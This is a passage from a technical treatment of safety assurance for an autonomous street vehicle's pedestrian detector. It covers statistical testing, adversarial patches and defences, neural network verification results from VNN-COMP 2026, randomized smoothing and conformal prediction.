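Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen n successes and no failure can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so n failure-free trials support a claimed failure rate p of about 3/n. The earlier 99.9% requirement, which needed 2,995 encounters, is an example.

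The rule of three also applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Li Bo cited a limit for automated driving of one failure per 10,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred test vehicles driving ten hours a day would complete in a month. If missed pedestrians may account for only a tenth of the limit, the same fleet would have to drive for 300 days without missing one. To show a rate of at most one death per billion hours, it would have to drive for more than 8,000 years without a death.

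A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 47,000 hours instead of 30,000, because software with a failure rate right at the limit would too often pass a shorter test with at most one failure. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the operating domain, so nine frames of the same pedestrian do not count as nine trials. If the developer retrains the detector, the count of hours starts again unless there is a further argument that the old hours still apply. Hours tested without an attacker provide no evidence of how the software would perform under attack.

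The 95% means that if software were exactly at the limit, 95 out of 100 such tests would produce at least one failure. It does not mean that this detector has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the detector, which the test results then update.

### What a coarse failure log can hide

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses prior beliefs of this kind and examines how much detail the log must contain. Its example is a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. A coarse log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

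The assessor in the example starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a chosen limit. Such an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, so Salako and Muhammad consider every distribution that fits the stated beliefs and report the lowest resulting confidence. This technique is called conservative Bayesian inference.

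As long as the monitor never fails, the coarse log does no harm, and every version of the calculation requires the same number of successes. But if the monitor fails once after some 900 billion successful decisions, an assessor using the coarse log regains 95% confidence after roughly ten billion further successes. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

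In another version, the assessor assumes a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each type of failure, so every acceptable monitor might make only one kind of error. If the monitor then makes the other kind even once, the most sceptical reading is that it cannot be acceptable, and no number of later successes changes that.

Here, missing detail made a cautious calculation more optimistic. When an assessor has only a log that doesn't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures into types and using the lowest. For the street vehicle, it would be simpler to record from the start whether each failure was a missed pedestrian or a false detection.

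They also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence at first rises with the number of successes but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Their model does not cover mistakes in the log, and it gives failure rates per decision, which a developer still has to convert into harm per hour or kilometre.

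### Credible simulation

Few developers can drive for the hours that the 3/n rule requires, so much of the testing takes place in simulation. In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. Qualification covers the environment's performance, development process and use. UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. The standard supports the evidence they submit but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

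Even with a qualified simulator, simulated encounters can count among the n trials only if the simulator produces them about as often as they occur in use and its images make the detector fail where real images would. Agnihotri and colleagues' results suggest that the second condition could hold for snow but not for fog. A developer would do well to justify each condition separately.

### Small changes to every pixel

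None of these methods works for malicious noise, because an attacker does not sample noise from a profile. Digital attacks, which alter the image after the camera has recorded it, are the easiest to study. The largest change allowed is called the *perturbation budget*, ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers commonly allow each colour value to change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

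The tester looks for the most damaging change within the budget, usually with full knowledge of the model's weights. Because the search may miss that change, accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a better search can lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports scores for the same ImageNet models under a single 100-step attack and under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. One model scored 48.4% under the single attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another scored 46.0% and 43.1%, so the stronger test reversed their order.

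### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence puts the attacker into the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. *Adversarial training* minimises the loss after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here f is the model, x an image, y its correct label, δ the change to the image, and ‖δ‖ the size of that change. For each batch of images, the program first searches for a δ that makes the loss large, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The repeated search makes training take several times as much computation, but the finished model takes no longer to run than before, which is an advantage over defences that add work to every frame.

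Defending an image classifier against malicious noise usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended classifiers with undefended models because papers on defences seldom report this difference. The 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack. Undefended models of the same designs averaged 8.5 points more on clean images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the gap was 17.5 points, though many of those comparisons used a related design rather than the same one. Only two of the defended models beat their undefended counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

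Dong and colleagues saw the same effect in a single comparison on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, where adversarial training raised the error on ordinary test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. It still lowered the failure rate in their weighted assessment, which counts errors on slightly altered images as well as on the originals.

By a rough calculation from Bunzel's ImageNet averages, which assumes that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Few vehicles will face attacks that often. The case for adversarial training in a vehicle therefore has to be that errors caused by attacks do more harm than ordinary errors, perhaps because the attacker chooses a dangerous moment. The developer should make that argument explicitly, because the loss of clean accuracy affects every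 pedestrian on every trip.

The defence also applies only to the perturbation budget used in training. A model trained against tiny changes to all pixels has not been trained against a patch, which can change a few pixels by any amount.

### Patches, signs and false signals

An attacker can use a patch without access to the vehicle's computers, which makes patches the more realistic threat on a street. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 94 patches, most of them meant to hide people, on 11 detectors. Average precision for people was 30.7 without a defence. The best of nine practical defences, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. If an attacker can pick the patch, a defence's lowest result matters more than its mean, and the defences differed far more in their lowest results. NutNet's lowest was 55.8. Another defence, LGS, averaged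 71.6 but fell as low as 29.6.

NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image in these tests, more than twice the 33 milliseconds between the street vehicle's frames. PAD, which was almost as accurate, took about 30 seconds.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them at distances of up to 9 metres. The patches became less effective as distance increased, with average precision rising from 60 to 85. Defences performed worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. PAD performed much worse than in the digital tests because it tended to misclassify people as patches and remove them from the image. These distances are too short for the results to be of much use in assessing the street vehicle, which needs 13 metres to stop.

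Attacks on single images also provide little evidence about a vehicle that combines many. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined the sign recognition in commercial vehicles. These systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent its detection in frame after frame, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only briefly. Wang and colleagues identify this memory as one likely reason why published attacks did worse than expected on commercial systems. They calculate that attack success rates for the model alone can differ from those for the whole system by about 50 percentage points.

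A recognition system's memory of signs offers little protection against fake ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that altered signs produced a false reading on the displays of production cars in 97% of drives past them. The test took place on one sunny afternoon, with ten drives per scenario, and measured what appeared on the display, not whether a car changed speed.

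The street vehicle similarly tolerates missed detections. It needs only three correct detections in nine frames, so an attacker has to hide the pedestrian in at least seven. If a patch worked in half of all frames, independently of one another, it would defeat the vehicle in 9% of encounters. If it worked in every frame of half the encounters and failed in the rest, it would defeat the vehicle in 50%. The second pattern is more plausible because the same patch stays in view throughout an encounter. Developers should therefore count successful attacks per encounter rather than per frame.

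*Sensor spoofing* feeds a sensor false signals, such as wrong satellite positions or LiDAR reflections from objects that are not there. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri surveyed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and describe industry practice against such attacks as relatively mature. They are more concerned about vehicles that rely mainly on cameras, where one perception error can pass straight into planning and control. A spoofing test needs its own limits on the attacker, such as how many false points they can create and where. Simulated snow is no substitute for this test, because it scatters false points at random, while a spoofer would arrange them in the shape of an obstacle.

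### Why defences fail against adapted attacks

Many defences look effective because the testers used attacks designed for an undefended model. The attacker defined at the start of this section maximises the failure of the whole system, including any defence the developer has added. Adversarial patches made without regard to the defence are therefore optimised against the wrong system. An *adaptive attack* takes the defence into account from the beginning.

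Zheng and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass many of the patch defences. SAC, which finds patches and blanks them out, was among the easiest to bypass. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which an attacker can avoid. Defences held up better when they responded to a feature that nearly all effective patches share, because a patch without that feature is weaker.

PAD also held up well, because its large and complicated model makes the attacker's search difficult. DIFFender's random steps have much the same effect. This kind of robustness is less reassuring, since a difficult search does not show that no effective patch exists, and a later attacker may search better. Only a certificate can rule out every patch of a stated size.

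Testing against a fixed collection of patches can give misleading results even without an adaptive attacker. SAC kept average precision at 51.8 against one familiar kind of patch, but at only 4.2 against another, called AdvCloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which did not include AdvCloak, average precision against AdvCloak rose to 71.3. More varied training data helps, but the original SAC would have looked acceptable in a test that used only the first kind of patch.

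### Does one kind of tolerance carry over to the other?

*SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the largest comparison of object detectors, measured 61 of them under both digital attacks and common corruptions and found no correlation between tolerance of one and tolerance of the other. However, according to the paper, scores under the worst corruptions were so low that they hardly allow a conclusion. Detectors that did well on clean images also tended to do well on corrupted ones. Among segmentation models, tolerance of corruption and tolerance of attack were positively but not strongly correlated, and only for attacks that limit the total size of the change. Attacks that limit the change to each pixel defeated almost every model, so the scores varied too little to show a correlation.

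These grounds only weakly suggest that tolerance of natural noise and tolerance of malicious noise are unrelated, but they are enough reason not to accept one as evidence of the other. A developer who has tested the vehicle in rain therefore still has to test it against adversarial patches.

The two kinds of noise can also occur together. Kumar and Agarwal (*The Unseen Adversaries*, 2026) added random pixel noise to images that already contained a patch. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, was 82.7% on clean images, 60.9% with a patch, and 12.5% with a patch and noise that turns scattered pixels to extreme values. ViT-B/16, a newer design, was 62.8% accurate under the same combination.

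Part of that drop must come from the noise alone, and the accuracy figures do not show how much. The attack success rate is more informative. For ResNet-50, it rose from 7% to 30% when the noise was combined with the patch. This rate evidently counts only some errors, because it was 26% for another model in the study that gave wrong answers more than 90% of the time. If it counts images that received the label the attacker wanted, noise alone would seldom raise it, and the patch itself must have become more effective.

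Zheng and colleagues' photographs support the same conclusion, since their printed patches worked better in dim light and the defences worked worse. Patch tests for the street vehicle should therefore include the darkest and wettest conditions in its operating domain, where an attacker would have the best chance of success.

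## Proving tolerance of bounded input changes

A *certificate* is a proof, either absolute or at a stated confidence level, that no input change within the perturbation budget alters the output in a forbidden way. The two main ways to obtain one for a neural network are *exhaustive verification*, which analyzes the network's arithmetic to cover all permitted inputs at once, and *randomized smoothing*, which runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and draws a statistical conclusion from the outputs.

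### The question a verifier answers

A classifier gives each class k a score fₖ(x) and answers with the highest-scoring class. Let y be the correct class of image x. The classifier tolerates every change of up to ε per colour value if

f_y(x′) − fₖ(x′) > 0 for every other class k and every x′ whose colour values all lie within ε of those of x.

The difference on the left is the *margin* of y over k. A *verifier* is a program that proves that every margin stays positive, finds a *counterexample* (an x′ for which some margin is zero or negative), or runs out of time.

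Testing every x′ is infeasible. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values. Even if each could only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible images would have more than 71,000 digits.

Proving that an object detector tolerates bounded input changes first requires defining which changes in its output are forbidden. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark in which the property holds if at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. This property is suited to checking for missed pedestrians, but it does not rule out extra boxes, so a detector could pass and still make the vehicle brake for objects that are not there.

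### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Both are 0 in the original image, and the attacker may move each of them anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The margin of "pedestrian" over "background" is m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The verifier has to show that m stays above 0.

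The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. Their sum is at most 4, so m is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This bound is valid, but it doesn't settle whether the network tolerates the input changes, because it permits a negative margin.

The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range separately, without accounting for the inputs the neurons share. In a deep network, the resulting error tends to grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

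*Linear bounds* keep some of the lost information. For z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both neurons with this line gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do when each neuron was represented only by a range. The margin is now at least −0.5, which is better but still inconclusive. The remaining error comes from the gap between ReLU and the line, which is widest at z = 0.

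*Branch-and-bound* closes that gap by splitting the problem into cases in which ReLU is exactly linear:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no more work.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0. The sum is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If both are positive, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

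The margin is at least 0.5 in every case, so the property holds. The attacker can reduce the margin to 0.5 by setting x₁ to 1, so no better bound exists.

If the signs of k neurons are undecided, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. Good bounds settle many of them early, as in the first case above, where the sign of x₁ − x₂ never had to be determined. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines to make them as tight as possible, uses each split when computing the bounds, and processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Ladner and colleagues report that GPU-based tools of this design performed best in 2026, as they had the year before.

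### What verifiers proved in 2026

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run each verifier on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Even with this penalty, a tool that guessed would gain points on average if it were right more than 93.75% of the time. An assurance case needs a stricter standard, because a single false proof could conceal a serious fault.

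The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Over the 24 benchmarks of the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, a newcomer that Claude Code wrote in two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University, came second with 2,279 points and no wrong answers. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists α,β-CROWN first, among seven tools, in the previous year.

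A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of what branching contributes. It looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It proved 544 properties to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, but it also ran without a GPU.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the control and vision benchmarks.

| Task of the network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
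|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable control of a drone | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Object detection, simplified | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classification, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

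It solved every problem in the two control benchmarks. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, some took days to solve and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images that basic linear bounds could already handle, so the table understates how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image. The object detector uses a much smaller network than the real detector it is based on, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels, so a pedestrian 20 metres away might cover a handful of pixels.

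No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which use weights of only +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. For 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a small image change that makes the network misclassify the sign. A developer would learn more from those 36 images than from most of the proofs, because each shows a fault that anybody can reproduce.

### Size, difficulty and accuracy

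The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average of 20 minutes allowed for each, although some of these properties let the attacker change just one pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The drone benchmark has a network of only 275 weights, but no tool other than α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than 12% of it. Another benchmark rewrites networks to have more undecided neurons, which makes them harder to verify even though they still compute the same thing.

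Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst change that a search can find, whereas *certified training* uses bounds on every permitted change. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with certified training and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a budget of 2 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, one CIFAR-10 network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved tolerance for 66.0%. For a network of the same design with a budget of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on only 5% of all the images, so most of the gap between accuracy and proven tolerance comes from the networks rather than the verifier.

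The street vehicle needs three correct detections in the nine frames of an encounter. If a proof succeeds for any three of those frames, no attack within the budget can prevent the three detections, even one that alters every frame differently. If proofs succeeded on 66% of frames independently, about 99% of encounters would have at least three successful proofs. That share could fall to 66% if the successes were bunched in the same encounters, as a patch's successes tend to be.

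### How far to trust a verifier

Some answers scored as proofs in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It still earned full marks on a benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, with 59 such answers and one counterexample. The organisers seldom know the right answer in advance, so they generally cannot penalise a false "holds" unless another tool produces a counterexample.

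A similar doubt applies to the tool ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark excludes images for which an ordinary attack succeeds, and the researchers who proposed it warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, and the other plants counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On the second, the organisers penalised the verifiers NeuralSAT eight times and α,β-CROWN once. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

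Rounding causes a different problem because many verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but computers run them in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. The result can depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. A counterexample very close to the boundary between two classes may therefore work in one program and fail in another.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by up to a small tolerance. This changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted input range, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then ran it through a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property only if a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool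 still got its points, but the result could not count against a tool that had proved the property.

The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them. A proof about the mathematical description of the street vehicle's network therefore may not hold for the network on the vehicle's processor, particularly if the developer has compressed the weights to save memory. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, the developer could require a proof that the margin exceeds a small positive number larger than any plausible rounding error.

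### Randomized smoothing

Exhaustive verification has to follow every operation in the network. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for any size and design. Given an image x, it

1. makes n copies and adds independent random noise to every colour value, from a bell curve with standard deviation σ;
2. classifies each copy with the original network f;
3. answers with the class that gets the most votes.

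The result is a new classifier g, the *smoothed* version of f. Let p_A be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5 because 93.3% of the curve lies below 1.5.

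Noisy copies of the input x form a cloud around it. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud moves by the same distance. The original and shifted clouds overlap, so a network that classifies nearly all of the original cloud as "pedestrian" must also classify part of the shifted cloud that way. The proof gives a lower bound on the size of that part.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, set out the argument, which relies on a classical result about statistical tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Consider every conceivable network that answers "pedestrian" on the first cloud with probability p_A. The worst of them gives that answer only at the points that are least likely under the second cloud relative to the first. For two bell-shaped clouds, those points fill everything on one side of a flat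 boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Only the direction of the move then matters, and the probability of "pedestrian" on the altered image is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal when r = R, so the winner keeps its lead at any smaller distance. Since the worst conceivable network is probably much worse than the real one, the true safe distance may be larger than R.

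### The number of copies and the time they take

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from the votes. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the p for which pⁿ = 0.001, by the same reasoning as the earlier rule of three. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The table shows the result for σ = 0.5. The times assume 1.1 milliseconds per copy, which matches a figure that *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites from the original work on the method. In that work, one ImageNet picture took about 110 seconds with up to 100,000 copies on a 2018 graphics card.

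| Copies, all in agreement | p_A at least | Certified distance R | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.794 | 0.41 | 0.033 s |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 1.1 s |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 | 110 s |

The street vehicle has 33 milliseconds per frame, enough to process 30 copies at this speed if the GPU does nothing else. If one pass through the detector takes 30 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, and the copies run one after another, there is time for only one. A thousand copies would take 30 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 300 metres.

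Exhaustive verification adds no computation while the vehicle is driving, because the developer does it beforehand and the vehicle runs the network unchanged. With smoothing, the vehicle has to classify noisy copies of every frame, even when the certified distance isn't needed, because the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g and not to the original network f.

The 99.9% confidence also applies to each frame separately. At 30 frames a second, it permits up to one overstated distance every 33 seconds on average. A claim about a whole journey would need much higher confidence per frame, and therefore more copies.

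The noise is very strong. When colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is a standard deviation of about 127 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network cannot recognise much in such pictures. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, and only 8.4% of test images got a correct and certified answer. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%, or 41.4% when the certified distance had to be at least 0.5. The developer therefore has to retrain the network for smoothing, which usually reduces its accuracy on clean images.

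### Cheaper certificates

The safest way to save time is to stop drawing copies once the votes are clear enough. This requires statistical methods that remain valid when the stopping time depends on the data. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, one such method reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy hardly changed, and the meaning of the certificate stayed the same.

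RRISE replaces the copies with a prediction. Park and colleagues run the slow method on the training images, then train a second network to predict the vote shares from a clean image. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images to set a safety margin, which they subtract from every later prediction of p_A. On the road, one pass through the second network would replace classifying 10,000 copies.

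| Images | Certified with 10,000 copies | Certified with RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

After 50,000 to 100,000 images, the preparation has saved as much work as it required. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers that many images in less than an hour. However, these results are at 75% confidence for both methods, far below the 99.9% used above.

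RRISE also weakens the guarantee against an attacker in two ways. First, the safety deduction is valid only on average over images like those in the held-out set. Park and colleagues recommend recalibration if the images change, but an attacker can choose an image for which the prediction is too optimistic. Second, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer everywhere near x, but the vehicle would run the second network, an ordinary neural network. The certificate does not rule out that a small change to x could alter that network's answer.

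Lin and colleagues instead use Laplace-bridged smoothing. They run the network once and use its derivatives to approximate how noise in the image would spread the class scores. They then sample from this approximate distribution, which takes little computation because it has one number per class instead of one per colour value. The time fell to 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 10.8 seconds for an ImageNet image. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer of a kind used in robots, a compact network took 1.2 seconds instead of 33.3. On a Raspberry Pi 4 it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691, which is 494 times faster. Even 0.7 seconds is 21 frames, more than twice the nine the street vehicle has.

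The faster method may not certify the same thing. It reports correct and certified answers for 85.4% of CIFAR-10 images, using a network trained without noise, whereas sampling 100,000 noisy copies gave 8.4% for such a network. A direct count over that many samples is very accurate, so the two figures are very unlikely to describe the same smoothed classifier. The most likely explanation is that the approximation treats the network as linear around each image, which is reasonable for slight noise but not for noise of 127 steps. The accompanying theorem bounds only one part of the approximation error, and only when the scores vary little. Until somebody checks the approximate probabilities against direct counts, a safety argument should treat the results as estimates rather than certificates.

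### Inputs of more than one kind

A vehicle's planner might use a camera image together with a discrete message, such as the state of a traffic light. An attacker could alter both. Separate certificates for the image and the message do not prove that the planner tolerates changes to both at once, because two changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together.

Delattre and colleagues extend the proof to such cases. They add bell-curve noise to the image, replace some of the words or categories at random, and apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to the combination. Their main test is on a filter for offensive combinations of a picture and a text that are each harmless alone. Over about 100 examples, the average certified distance for images was 3.76 if the attacker could also append one *token* (a word or part of a word) to the text, compared with 3.99 if the text was fixed. The trade-off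 was sharper in a test on census data, where over 30% of cases were still certifiable at a distance of 1.9 in the numerical data with no categories altered, but none were certifiable beyond 0.75 with two altered.

The filter's distances look much larger than those in the table of copies, mainly because the filter flags a combination as offensive if the probability of that answer exceeds 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000, instead of taking a majority vote. With σ = 1, this threshold alone adds 3.9 to the certified distance. Such a low threshold may suit a content filter if blocking too much is preferable to blocking too little, but a vehicle that braked whenever one noisy copy in 22,000 was classified as showing a pedestrian would be stopped most of the time.

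Certification took about 500 seconds per example on an H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

### Do small budgets describe real attackers?

One objection to all these certificates is that nobody attacks a vehicle by changing every colour value very slightly. A certified distance of 0.75, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, allows each value to change by 0.75 ÷ √150,528, or 0.0019, which is about half a step on the scale of 0 to 255. Concentrated on a patch that covers 2% of the image, it allows about 3.5 steps per value. A printed patch of that size can easily change values by 100 steps, a distance of more than 21, which is far larger than any in the table of copies.

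The usual reason for small budgets is that an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed. That makes sense for a photograph that a person will look at, but nobody inspects a vehicle's camera frames one by one, so an intruder who could alter them digitally would have little reason to keep the changes small. Small budgets also don't cover weather, as Hawkins and colleagues warned in the AMLAS guidance.

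One reply is that a network that fails when its input changes only slightly has a fault worth knowing about, regardless of who might exploit it. The 36 traffic sign counterexamples support this. This is a good reason to use verifiers to look for faults, but a successful proof still isn't evidence that the network tolerates patches or rain.

A better reply is to change the set of permitted inputs. Xiang and colleagues' patch certificates allow any change at all within a small region, which matches the attacker in the sample requirement. Verifiers can also handle changes with a physical meaning if somebody can express them as part of the network. Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks of this kind:

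- One places an image generator in front of a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier varies the true distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, not the individual pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.
- Another uses a generator that slants handwritten digits. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.
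- A third covers slight movements of a camera indoors. Three tools solved 99 of 100 problems.

The camera benchmark still covers only movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that the street vehicle travels in a millionth of a second. The generators allow larger changes, but the proof then covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a pedestrian in a carnival costume. A developer who relies on such a proof therefore needs separate evidence that the generator's images include what the camera will record. The comparison of artificial with real fog suggests that a realistic appearance is not enough.

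## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction* deals with whether an answer is right, whereas a certificate proves only that the answer would stay the same under small input changes. The program outputs a set of labels instead of one, and the set contains the true label with a probability, called the *coverage*, that the developer chooses in advance. The method works with any model, although a poor model produces larger sets.

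### Choosing the threshold

The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the developer did not use for training. Suppose the street vehicle has a program that labels objects near the road, and the developer has 999 calibration images and accepts an error rate α of 10%. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each calibration image, compute a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
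2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold q.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and output all labels that score q or less.

If q is 0.8, the set includes every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the model gives an image probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "signpost", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}.

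### Why the coverage is at least 90%

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 999 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same operating domain satisfy this assumption. Let S be the score of the new image's true label.

- S and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 numbers. If there are no ties, S is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
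- S is at most q exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 900/1,000.
- The set contains the true label exactly when S is at most q.

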